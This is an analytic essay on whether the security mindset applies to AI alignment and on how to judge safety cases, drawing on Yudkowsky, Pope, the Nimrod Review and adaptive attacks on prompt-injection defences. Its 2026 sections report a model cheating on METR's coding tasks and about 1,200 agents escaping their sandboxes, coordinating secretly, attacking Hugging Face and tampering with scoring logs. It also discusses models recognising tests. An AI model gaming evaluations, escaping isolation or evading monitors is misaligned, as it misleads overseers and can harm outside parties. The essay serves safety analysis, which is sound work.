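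The two views are also closer than they look, since hashing is a way of assuming breach. The designer supposes that someone has read the file and makes sure that this isn't a disaster. The remaining dispute is over whether a solid primary defence is available. One is available for storing strong passwords, but Educated Guesswork (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, concludes that nobody knows how to completely secure AI agents that read text from strangers, and that the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage it can do. Yudkowsky's preference is right where a solid defence exists, but it is little help to someone who has to run a system when nobody has found one.

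### OpenBSD and a flaw from 1998

Yudkowsky illustrates the deep attitude with OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers put security first. According to Coral, they treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. An ordinary paranoid would ask for proof that an attacker could use the crash to steal data. Someone with the deeper skill would reason that the system wasn't supposed to crash, so at least one of her beliefs about it must be false, and she has no idea what else might follow.

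Vadim Fomin posted a comment on LessWrong in which a friend who uses OpenBSD objected that the system often crashes on purpose. A program can call the pledge function to declare which system functions it needs, and OpenBSD kills it if it uses any others. An old feature of the printf function lets carelessly written programs modify memory. The Linux and macOS manuals include warnings about it, while OpenBSD stops any program that uses it. Even a crash of the whole system can help, because OpenBSD restarts with its core rearranged at random, so an attacker who guessed wrong has to start over.

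The objection corrects Yudkowsky's description but arguably strengthens his example. Calling pledge makes part of a program's safety-story explicit, and the system stops the program as soon as that part turns out to be false.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a serious flaw in OpenBSD. Fortune (2026) reported that the flaw had since been patched and that, according to Anthropic, it had gone undiscovered for 27 years. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) confirms the finding and traces the flaw to code that OpenBSD added in 1998. The flaw let a stranger crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections.

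Computers that exchange data over the internet number the bytes they send so that the receiver can report which ones arrived. OpenBSD kept a list of the gaps in these reports. When a report came in, OpenBSD checked whether the end of the reported range was plausible but did not check the start. This was normally harmless. A crash required a single report that both closed the only gap and opened a new one. That seemed impossible, because the range would have to start at or before the old gap and also after the last byte received.

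It was possible because the numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, and the program ordered any two numbers by the shorter way round. Suppose the gap starts at 3 o'clock, the last byte received is at 5, and an attacker reports a range that starts at 10. Going from 3 to 10 is shorter backwards, so 10 counts as *before* 3. Going from 5 to 10 is shorter forwards, so 10 also counts as *after* 5. OpenBSD's clock had 2<sup>32</sup> positions, and the comparison was reliable only for numbers less than half the clock apart. Genuine numbers were always that close, but the program didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could send a number that was too far away.

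The flaw supports Yudkowsky's policy, because a developer who added the missing check on principle would have prevented the crash without foreseeing it. The missing check was a harmless failure of the sort Felten described. In the neutral language of Coral's exercise, the program assumed that "any two numbers it compares are less than 2<sup>31</sup> apart", but the code did not ensure this.

Developers known for this attitude left the assumption in place for 27 years, which counts against the idea that the attitude is enough. A developer can treat every false belief as an emergency and still not notice that she holds one. Carlini and colleagues exposed the assumption by searching for attacks. They told copies of the model to find a vulnerability, pointed each at a different file, and ran the search about a thousand times for under $20,000.

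Yudkowsky could reply that he never promised perfection. Coral says that people with the security mindset sometimes fail to build secure systems, and that people without it always fail if the system is at all complex. That claim is hard to test on one flaw, so comparing OpenBSD with other systems is more useful. The worst flaw the model found in OpenBSD let an attacker crash it. In FreeBSD, a related system, the model found a flaw that let a stranger take complete control of the machine. This mildly favours OpenBSD, but Carlini and colleagues didn't set out to compare the two, and a fair test would require equally thorough searches of programs that do similar jobs.

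## Whether the security mindset applies to AI alignment

Yudkowsky was less interested in passwords than in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Near the end of MIRI's first dialogue, he explains that he was attempting a similar exercise for alignment. In the second dialogue, Coral suggests that a system needs a security professional's care whenever it must be robust under strong optimization pressure, which can come from inside or outside the system. An AI system may have no attacker, so the case for treating alignment like security rests mostly on the pressure from inside.

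### The argument from search

Yudkowsky gives many of his reasons in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a page he wrote for an online reference work. Combined with the dialogues, they form an argument with three premises:

1. Training searches a huge space of possible models, and a capable model searches a huge space of possible actions.
2. Such searches tend to find the rare cases in which the designers' assumptions are false.
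3. Some of the resulting failures are irreversible.

He concludes that alignment needs the same standards as security. Designers should assume a new scheme is flawed until it has survived sustained attack, and they should fix strange failures even when they can't see how these would cause harm.

The premise about training is easy to accept, because nobody chooses the final values of a neural network's weights, the many adjustable numbers it contains. Engineers choose the examples and the scoring rule. Gradient descent, the usual training method, then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in the direction that improves the network's score.

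A small calculation shows why searching puts pressure on assumptions. Suppose that one option in a million gets its score through a loophole, and that any such option outscores every honest one. Someone who picks a single option at random will almost certainly miss the loophole. A search that samples *n* options at random and keeps the best will end up with a loophole with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^n,$$

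which is about 63 percent for a million options and 99.995 percent for ten million. The search needs no ill will, only a score and enough attempts.

Arbital illustrates this with AIXI, a mathematical design for an intelligent agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI tries to maximize a number that arrives through a reward channel. Hutter imagined that its makers would control the number and so train the agent to do what they wanted. Nick Hay, one of his students, pointed out that AIXI could get a higher total by seizing the channel. AIXI would still be following its design, since its only goal is to maximize the number. But no computer can run AIXI, so the example shows what a specification implies, not what a trained network will do.

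In another example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an AI for getting better at compressing the data from its senses. He thought this would lead it to do science and create art, because both involve finding patterns. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI could earn much more reward by building devices that encrypt long strings of zeros and later reveal the key. Data that had looked random would then compress to almost nothing.

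The argument depends more than it seems to on the premise that failures are irreversible. Yudkowsky writes that if NASA's engineers learned that a space probe's software would crash when the planets lined up, they would fix it, even if they didn't expect that to happen during the mission. They have no adversary, but they can't repair a lost probe. The developer of a word processor can reasonably wait for a customer to complain. A reader of MIRI's second dialogue who had worked on fraud for a consultancy made a similar point about banks. They lose some money to fraud every year but don't buy the elaborate precautions that security experts recommend, because the losses are a tiny part of their costs. Coral herself accepts fixing bugs as they appear if the software can't destroy anything important. Someone could therefore believe that search finds flaws and still reject the conclusion, because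 they expect developers to have time to repair them.

### Approval instead of a stop button

Yudkowsky once discussed how to monitor an AI that might improve itself overnight, while its programmers were away. The other person thought such fast improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that a designer shouldn't have to guess the speed, and that if the system is harmful above a certain speed, the designer has written the wrong program.

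An operator with a stop button keeps the system safe only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

An operator who checks the system every eight hours is relying on harm taking longer than that. Yudkowsky proposes instead that the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount, until a programmer has checked the changes. It would also wait for permission before using a new capability. The argument for safety then no longer depends on harm taking longer than eight hours, because the system would not pass either point while the operator is asleep.

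The design still depends on the assumptions that the system measures its improvement correctly, that it cannot act without permission, and that the operator understands what she is approving. An operator who gets hundreds of requests a day may stop reading them. Yudkowsky admits that the system may not work as intended, but he prefers that problem to a system that can do harm while working exactly as intended. His design is an improvement in the same sense as hashing passwords, provided the new assumptions are easier to check than a guess about how fast AI will improve.

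### Where Yudkowsky thinks the fields differ

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that alignment and computer security are the same problem. Arbital includes several differences:

| | Computer security | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Exists whatever the designer does | Exists only if the designers build one |
| First line of defence | Stop attackers from getting what they want | Build an AI that doesn't want to do harm |
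| Why a strange failure matters | An attacker may combine it with others | It shows that the designers have the wrong algorithm |
| Strongest opponent | Designers can make an attack very expensive, even for a government | Designers probably can't keep out something far cleverer than people |

The most important difference is in the first line of defence. An AI developer has some influence over its system's goals, whereas a bank can't choose what burglars want. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that designers should avoid ever having to outwit a superhuman AI. Under the "Omni Test" he proposes, designers ask whether an AI would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, they have built the wrong AI, even if it is currently too weak to hurt anyone.

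Nobody can run this test on a real system. Designers can only apply it to their safety-story, and how well they can answer it depends on what they know about the system. For AIXI, the answer follows from the definition, which states its goal. A trained network has billions of weights and no comparable statement of its goal, so its designers have to infer the answer from its behaviour and whatever they can learn by examining it.

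A critic who commented on the page distinguished two problems that Yudkowsky treats as one. Designers may optimize a system for *X* and regret getting *X*, as with AIXI's reward. Or they may optimize it for *X* and get a system that pursues a different goal, *Y*, that happened to coincide with *X* during training. The critic accepted that both problems are real but thought Yudkowsky had only asserted that the second resembles security. The reply was that a sufficiently advanced system pursuing *Y* might pretend to pursue *X*, so its good behaviour in tests would be poor evidence about its goal. This resembles a security problem only once such a system exists, and the two sides disagree about how likely training is to produce one.

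### Pope's objection

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope made the best-known case against applying the security mindset to AI alignment. He argued that few human activities resemble computer security, and that machine learning often behaves unlike any older field. For example, engineers can often swap components of a trained network without changing what it does, whereas swapping parts of a rocket would destroy it. He saw this as a reason to distrust intuitions from fields where small changes are fatal.

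Pope's main objection was that the laws that govern training are not an adversary. If a security measure blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers soon switch to the remaining 1 percent and the measure becomes nearly useless. Gradient descent does not search for ways around an alignment method, so Pope considered a method that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time very close to a full solution.

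Pope accepted that users attack AI systems after release, but noted that ChatGPT wasn't trying to defeat its own restrictions. He also didn't think good values have to withstand every possible input. Torture or starvation could make almost anyone behave badly, but we don't conclude from this that everyone has bad values. He thought it mattered more whether a system steers towards such situations or away from them. He added that the security mindset would be a terrible guide to raising children, who are our best example of intelligent beings acquiring values.

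Pope is right about gradient descent, which has no opinion about anybody's alignment method. His 99 percent is less comforting than it sounds, however. If developers train 50 powerful models and each has an independent 1 percent chance of turning out badly, the chance of at least one bad model is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39\%.$$

This is a disaster if nobody notices the bad model in time or nobody can correct it, so the argument again depends on whether failures are irreversible.

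Neural networks can tolerate having parts swapped. Like a clean run of tests, this is better evidence about how they handle accidents than about how they handle inputs chosen to do damage. Pope agreed that a clever user could make ChatGPT misbehave, so he can't have meant that networks are robust against such inputs.

### Selection without malice

Yudkowsky can also reply that his argument requires only selection, not hostility. Gradient descent selects weights that score well, including weights that cheat if cheating scores well. One of Pope's readers similarly wrote that training searches for a program that performs well on the chosen examples, and that most choices of examples and scoring rule would miss the narrow target of an aligned AI.

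But selection can only favour the bad options it finds. The calculation about loopholes assumed that the search samples options at random and keeps the best, whereas gradient descent starts from one set of weights and moves in small steps. Developers of language models also usually begin with a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Pope argued that this gives the model a sense of what people normally mean, so it generalizes sensibly from incomplete instructions. If he is right, loopholes may be far rarer among the models that training reaches than among all possible models.

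MIRI's first dialogue ends with a draft of the statement that would settle the matter. Yudkowsky grants that some settings of the weights would produce a model that works out how to kill its programmers. He would like to be able to say that gradient descent on a given scoring rule reaches only models with certain properties, and that no model with those properties does this. If *R* is the set of models that training can reach and *D* is the set of dangerous ones, the claim is

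$$R \cap D = \varnothing.$$

He concedes that even his draft still relies on the designer's wishes instead of neutral facts, and he doesn't name the properties.

Pope and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about *R* than about malice. Pope's evidence is that existing models mostly behave well and even express a preference for not being manipulated. Someone with the security mindset would ask whether this evidence covers the rare cases, especially in models more capable than those studied so far. Pope could fairly ask for evidence that those cases are bad. Both accept that a misaligned AI, once it existed, would be an adversary and would call for security thinking.

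The critic on Arbital also argued for finding workable approaches to controlling AI first and applying the security mindset to them later, because some approaches would fail for mundane reasons, such as making a system 100 times as expensive to run. The critic guessed that this would also have been the right order in the early days of cryptography. Coral would object that nobody can add robustness at the end. She estimates that a novel secure system takes at least 50 percent longer to build than an insecure one, or two years longer if that is less. The better order depends on how much of an early design would survive the later scrutiny, and neither side offers evidence about that.

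### The demand for a demonstration

Computer security guards against excessive suspicion by giving hackers no credit for arguing that a flaw exists until they have demonstrated it, ideally in a real product. The forum user lc describes this rule in *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism*. "POC" stands for "proof of concept", the two bars mean "or" in many programming languages, and "GTFO" is a rude way of telling someone to leave.

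According to lc, security needs this rule because people remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest, so researchers benefit from listing everything that might go wrong. Alarming predictions also make security researchers seem more important, and the field attracts people who already believe that security is a serious problem. Finally, beginners underestimate defenders. They keep devising attacks that almost work but fail because of some detail that a competent engineer had considered. lc compares them to chess players who see threats that aren't there.

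In an invented example, a partygoer warns the developer of fingerd, an early network program, that the C language makes it easy to corrupt memory by accident. Neither of them understands the problem well, so they agree on a defence against an attack that normally wouldn't work. Years later a different attack takes down most of the internet. In another version, the developer insists on a demonstration. The partygoer spends eight weeks building one, discovers his original idea was wrong, and returns with an attack that works. They then choose a defence that would stop it.

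The internet goes down in this version too, because someone eventually finds a way around the new defence. lc remarks that a person with the security mindset would have changed the language or the compiler to make such memory errors impossible. The demonstration helped the two people understand the attack better, but it didn't lead them to remove the assumption behind it.

lc also cites Rowhammer, the memory flaw that Dullien considers exploitable, as the kind of discovery that usually turns out not to work in practice. Both can be right, since an attack may work on one machine and fail on the servers of a careful cloud company. A demonstration establishes that a weakness exists under the conditions of the demonstration, and people can still disagree about how far those conditions extend.

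Demanding a proof of concept is reasonable when someone claims that a particular system has a particular flaw. It is less reasonable when someone merely doubts that a system has no flaws, because the claim of perfection is the stronger one. People should also prepare for some dangers before anyone can demonstrate them. Cryptographers held a conference on protecting messages from quantum computers in 2006, when the best-known demonstration of the relevant attack had factored the number 15. One of lc's readers pointed out that nobody should want a working demonstration of a misaligned superintelligence, and proposed a gentler rule that people must either show a proof of concept or admit that they are unsure.

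Experience in security suggests that alignment researchers will struggle to find the right fixes without demonstrated failures to learn from. *Security Mindset: Lessons from 20+ years of Software Security Failures Relevant to AGI Alignment*, a forum post by someone who has professionally attacked and defended computer systems since 2000, describes annual tests of one organization. The tester reported the same cross-site scripting flaw every year, because the organization kept filtering out the latest attack instead of fixing the way its pages displayed text. The industry needed many examples before it understood the correct repair. The tester fears that alignment researchers won't get many, because the first real failure may be fatal. This is a good reason to look for smaller failures now, and developers found some in 2026.

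### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, ran into one of these failures in June when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then estimates the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

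METR (2026) reports detecting cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. Cheating here means breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes to pass a task. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts. To show why, the table compares METR's estimates, as R&D World gives them, with an invented case in which a model attempts a task ten times, with three honest successes, four cheats and three failures.

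| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented case | Time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours |
| Leave it out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | 7 of 10, or 70% | Over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. The highest of its three estimates is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the cheating out didn't solve the problem, because it removed data on several of the longest tasks. That estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

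This is fairly direct evidence for the premise that search finds false assumptions. Tests of this kind rely on the assumption that a model that passes a task has done the task, but GPT-5.6 Sol often found another way to pass, even though nobody outside was attacking the test. METR observed this behaviour in a working model, so it is also the kind of demonstration that lc asks for.

METR's results support the rest of Yudkowsky's argument much less. METR noticed a lot of cheating, declined to endorse a number, and suffered no lasting harm. The results don't establish why the model cheats. Training may have rewarded it for passing tests by any means, but there are other possible explanations, and a model that exploits loopholes in coding tasks needn't have dangerous goals. METR also counted only the cheating it detected. OpenAI gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning, which should have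 helped it detect cheating, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication.

### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious assumption failed in July, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks by themselves. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that several of the models hacked their way out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

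OpenAI let three outside investigators spend a total of six days on its premises to examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days and that agents coordinated on an unauthorized shared "message board". A summary under the same title (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the number of agents using the board as about 1,200. Each was in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside.

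The assumption that failed was isolation, both between the agents and from the outside world. Lampson had worried in 1973 about one confined program passing information to its owner. Here the confined programs passed information to each other, which changes the risk as well as the secrecy. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has one chance in 1,000 of discovering a particular trick. If they are isolated, only about one agent will find it on average. If they can share discoveries, all of them can use it as soon as one does, and the chance of that is

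$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%.$$

Anyone who treats the agents as separate in a safety argument therefore underestimates what they can do together. Amber made the same mistake when she argued for several hidden keys and treated the thefts as independent.

The incident is also relevant to Pope's remark that adversarial pressure came from ChatGPT's users and not from ChatGPT. That was a fair description of a chatbot in 2023, but in the July 2026 incident the agents themselves searched for ways around their restrictions. However, OpenAI had asked them to look for weaknesses, though not in Hugging Face, because it was testing their hacking skills. The incident doesn't contradict Pope's claim about the laws of training, and it doesn't show how often agents with ordinary tasks would behave like this.

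What the incident shows about intent depends on what people mean by the word. The agents were clearly pursuing something, not just making random errors. Greenblatt reports that within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on the whole test, and that they then worked together for days to make the scoring program accept their cheats, including by trying to tamper with its logs. But this is consistent with agents that wanted a high score and didn't care how they got it, which is quite different from wanting to harm Hugging Face or escape human control. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged another agent's activity to be malicious.

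According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out in such cases whether agents took active steps to deceive people, whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Six days was too short to settle these questions, and METR acknowledges that doing so could take weeks or months.

People can also draw opposite conclusions about irreversible failures. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. A more optimistic reader could reply that people survived, investigated and learned from the agents' failure, which is how computer security has always improved. The incident is strong evidence that isolation can fail unexpectedly, but we can't infer from it whether a later failure will leave time for repairs.

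### The logistic success curve

In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral says that the value of a little extra caution depends on how good the developers' chances already are. Amber has invested in a company that plans to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, relies on a weak form of assurance by design intent. He dismisses the risk that someone will trick the drones into handing out money, because the company won't program them to give money to just anyone. Amber hopes that a few tips from Coral could raise the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent.

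Coral replies that advice multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1 and supposes that her tips would make his chances five times better. The odds would then be 200,000 to 1, and his chance of success would still round to zero. If *p* is the original chance and the odds improve by a factor of *k*, the new chance is

$$p' = \frac{kp}{1-p+kp}.$$

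Plotting the chance of success against the logarithm of the odds gives the S-shaped logistic curve of the dialogue's title. The curve is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same fivefold improvement has very different effects:

| Chance before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0004 |
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 47% | 32 |
| 50% | 83% | 33 |
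| 95% | 99% | 4 |

Coral herself mentions the case of 15 percent and says it would make sense to look for ways to raise it to 30 or 80 percent. Reaching 30 percent would mean multiplying the odds by about 2.4, and reaching 80 percent would mean multiplying them by about 23.

The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky invented the starting odds for a fictional company, and the advice depends on those odds. At a million to one against, Coral is right that Amber should look for a different project. At 15 percent, giving the same tips would be among the most valuable things anyone could do for the company. An AI developer can't tell from the curve which of these positions it is in. The fixed factor of five is also an assumption, and it may not hold, since advice that helps a careful team may do nothing for someone like Topaz, who doesn't want to hear it.

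Pope's estimate puts AI near the other end of the curve, where success is already likely. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, improving the odds of success fivefold raises the chance of success by only about four percentage points, but it cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 1 percent. Someone who agrees with Pope that alignment is probably easy could therefore still think the extra caution worthwhile.

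## How to judge a claim that a system is safe

Someone deciding whether to release an AI model or let an aircraft fly has to judge the makers' reasons for thinking that this particular system is safe, even if Pope and Yudkowsky still disagree about the odds. In some hazardous industries, the makers set out those reasons in a *safety case*. UK AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, quotes the British defence ministry's standard, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write "acceptably safe", so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

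### Claims, evidence and defeaters

According to *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a claim is a statement about a system that someone can evaluate as true or false. The author usually divides it into smaller claims, and an argument explains why the evidence supports each one. A fragment of a safety case for a login might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Nobody without Alice's password can open her account |
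| Sub-claim | The login form refuses every wrong password |
| Evidence | Three million test logins with wrong passwords, all of which failed |
| Argument | If the form accepted wrong passwords, at least one test would probably have succeeded |
| Assumption | The tests resemble what an attacker would send |

A critic challenges the case by listing *defeaters*, specific reasons it might be wrong. A defeater can be a fact that contradicts the claim, such as that the help desk resets passwords for anyone who knows the customer's birthday. It can be a problem with the evidence, such as tests that ran on last year's version of the program. It can also be a reason that sound evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, if every test used a username shorter than 52 characters, three million clean tests could not have revealed the flaw that Okta found.

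The author can answer a defeater by changing the system, finding more evidence, or recording the defeater as a remaining doubt. Answering defeaters is more productive than arguing over whether the whole case is convincing, because the author can see from each one what she would have to show.

Small doubts add up, however. Suppose that a case rests on ten assumptions and that a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is her confidence in assumption *i*, then

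$$1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\ \le\ P(\text{all ten hold})\ \le\ \min_i p_i.$$

Her confidence in the whole case should therefore be between 50 and 95 percent, depending on how closely the assumptions are connected. If they are independent, it should be about 60 percent. That figure doesn't account for any doubts that nobody wrote down.

### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, finished about a year and a half earlier. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, BAE Systems and the defence ministry's Nimrod team drew it up, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

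The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who specialized in aviation, to investigate. The executive summary of his October 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Haddon-Cave concluded that competent authors would have found two serious fire risks, one from a duct that carried hot air and the other from the modification that let the aircraft refuel in flight. He thought the ministry would then have dealt with the risks and XV230 would not have been lost.

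Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review, blamed the aircraft's flawed safety case on a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the conclusion treated the safety case as paperwork. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says he described the project as archaeology. The people writing the safety case saw their task as digging out old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, so they didn't look for gaps. Neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked the questions that might have exposed this.

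Thirty years of flying is evidence, but for a weaker claim than "safe". Suppose, to use invented figures, that the fleet had made 1,000 flights a year for 30 years without a fire of this kind. By the rule for failure-free tests, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 30,000 flights, or one fatal fire every ten years on average. The record also had two obvious defeaters, since engineers had modified the aircraft and it had grown old. Flights before the modification couldn't show that the modification was safe.

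In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) gave a longer list of the safety case's faults, including obscure language, too little input from the people who operated the aircraft, a failure to consider the aircraft's age, and "prior assumptions of safety". He called the result "paper safety". An earlier speech, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *“Piper 25” Oil & Gas UK Conference*, adds that reorganization and budget cuts distracted the ministry during the work.

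Haddon-Cave (2009) says in *Nimrod Review*, a statement he made that December, that the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent authority for military airworthiness. He also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists the qualities he wanted in a case, including that it be succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning written by the people responsible for the system. The new name is a good idea because it prompts the author to list dangers instead of offering reassurance. But an author who is sure there are no dangers can still list very few.

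### Leveson's charge of confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the form of a safety case is part of the problem. A safety case asks its authors to argue that a system is safe, and people who set out to argue for a conclusion tend to notice evidence that supports it and discount evidence against it. This *confirmation bias* can affect even honest and competent authors. Leveson would rather have engineers start from the harm and try to show how the system could cause it.

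Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod shows what happens when people write one badly. Haddon-Cave had as much reason as anyone to want safety cases abolished, but he tried to improve them. Engineers who never write their argument down are just as prone to bias, and nobody else can check their reasoning. A good safety case also has to include the defeaters and the answers to them, so the people writing it must spend some of their time arguing against their own claim. Risktec adds that the military had required safety cases only since 2002, while other industries had used them for longer. But those industries had struggled with similar problems, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

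The two sides are partly making different comparisons. A safety case is probably better than an unwritten belief that the system is fine, but it may be worse than a determined search for hazards. Researchers could test the second comparison by describing a plant with a known hidden danger to many engineering teams. They would ask half the teams to show that the plant was safe and the other half to find out how it could kill someone, then count how many teams in each half noticed the danger.

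The bias should matter most when the people who list the defeaters would rather not find any. Machine learning provides a natural test, because researchers often publish a defence with their own measurement of how well it works, and other researchers then attack it.

### Machine-learning defences in other people's hands

The pattern first appeared in programs that classify images. An attacker can often alter a picture slightly so that the program mislabels it, and from the mid-2010s researchers proposed many defences. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such pictures. In further studies in 2018 and 2020, researchers regularly broke defences from leading conferences with variations on simple, known attacks.

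In a *jailbreak*, a user persuades a language model to produce something its developers forbid. In a *prompt injection*, text from a stranger redirects a model that is working for somebody else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against one or the other. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after trying a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose automated one. The new tests used *adaptive attacks*, designed for each defence by someone who knows how it works. These attacks got past most of the 12 defences more than 90 percent of the time.

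| Defence | Result of the easier test | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 2% of attacks succeeded | 96% |
| Spotlighting | As few as 1% succeeded | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | As few as 1% succeeded | Above 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Missed almost no attacks | Bypassed in every case |

In the middle column, the figures for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching come from Nasr and colleagues, who ran a standard set of attacks, and the other two come from the defences' makers. The same defence looked nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on who chose the attacks. The most resistant of the 12, a filter called PIGuard, still let 71 percent of attacks through.

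Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On some of the tasks, the best automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded every time. A developer who relies only on automated attacks may therefore overestimate a defence.

One of the defences, MELON, depends partly on the attacker not knowing how it works. An attack designed without that knowledge succeeded 76 percent of the time, and one designed with it succeeded 95 percent. Secrecy helped a little, but a safety case shouldn't rely on it without a reason to believe that no attacker will read the published paper.

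If the 12 defences were a random sample, we could turn the rule for failure-free tests around. When all 12 fall, the share *q* of such defences that would fall is probably at least

$$q = 0.05^{1/12} \approx 78\%.$$

Nasr and colleagues picked well-known defences that used different techniques, so the sample wasn't random. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and, in some tests, could see a filter's confidence scores. Someone with less skill or patience would do worse, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. The results also don't show that every defence is hopeless. Training image classifiers against attacks that a program kept improving during the training produced some real robustness, though only against the kinds of attack it included.

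A reader of a safety case should ask who designed the attacks and whether they knew how the defence worked. According to Nasr and colleagues, the best evidence a tester can offer is that they tried as hard as possible to break the defence and failed.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, have only recently begun to write safety cases. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer could argue that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would prevent it from doing so, or that it would not use its capabilities to do so.

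Incapability is the easiest of these to check. UK AISI considers it sufficient for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, because existing models lack the necessary abilities. But the argument stops working as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's research, already refers to "critical cybersecurity capabilities" in its model GPT-6 Astra, so a safety case about hacking by that model has to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour. Evidence about safeguards often comes from the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues showed to be misleading. Evidence about behaviour can mislead for a different reason, since a model may recognize when someone is testing it.

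On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines titled "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. They don't cover use of the model by OpenAI's staff or customers.

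Several of the guidelines respond to likely defeaters. OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognize tests, and stopping if they do so too often. It also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and attacking its own sandboxes with models from the latest training runs. Zvi adds in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines call for dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and work out why. This is a good way to collect defeaters from those who know the project best.

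Zvi, a blogger who follows the AI industry, thought following the whole list would be a great improvement but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about the reliance on enumerating risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard blocked it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence against the claim that the model has no tendency to misbehave, whatever it shows about the safeguard.

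By 18 November the company had gone further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes it has introduced, and explains that it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Outsiders can't judge a safety case from an announcement that it exists, but OpenAI had also signed agreements two days earlier with four independent assessors. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the plans of one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

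1. Training did not reward models for undermining their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke them to do so.
3. Models have not tried to do so while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did try, its reasoning would reveal it.

The claim about staff use depends heavily on the claim about detection, because a clean record is good evidence only if the monitors would have detected an attempt.

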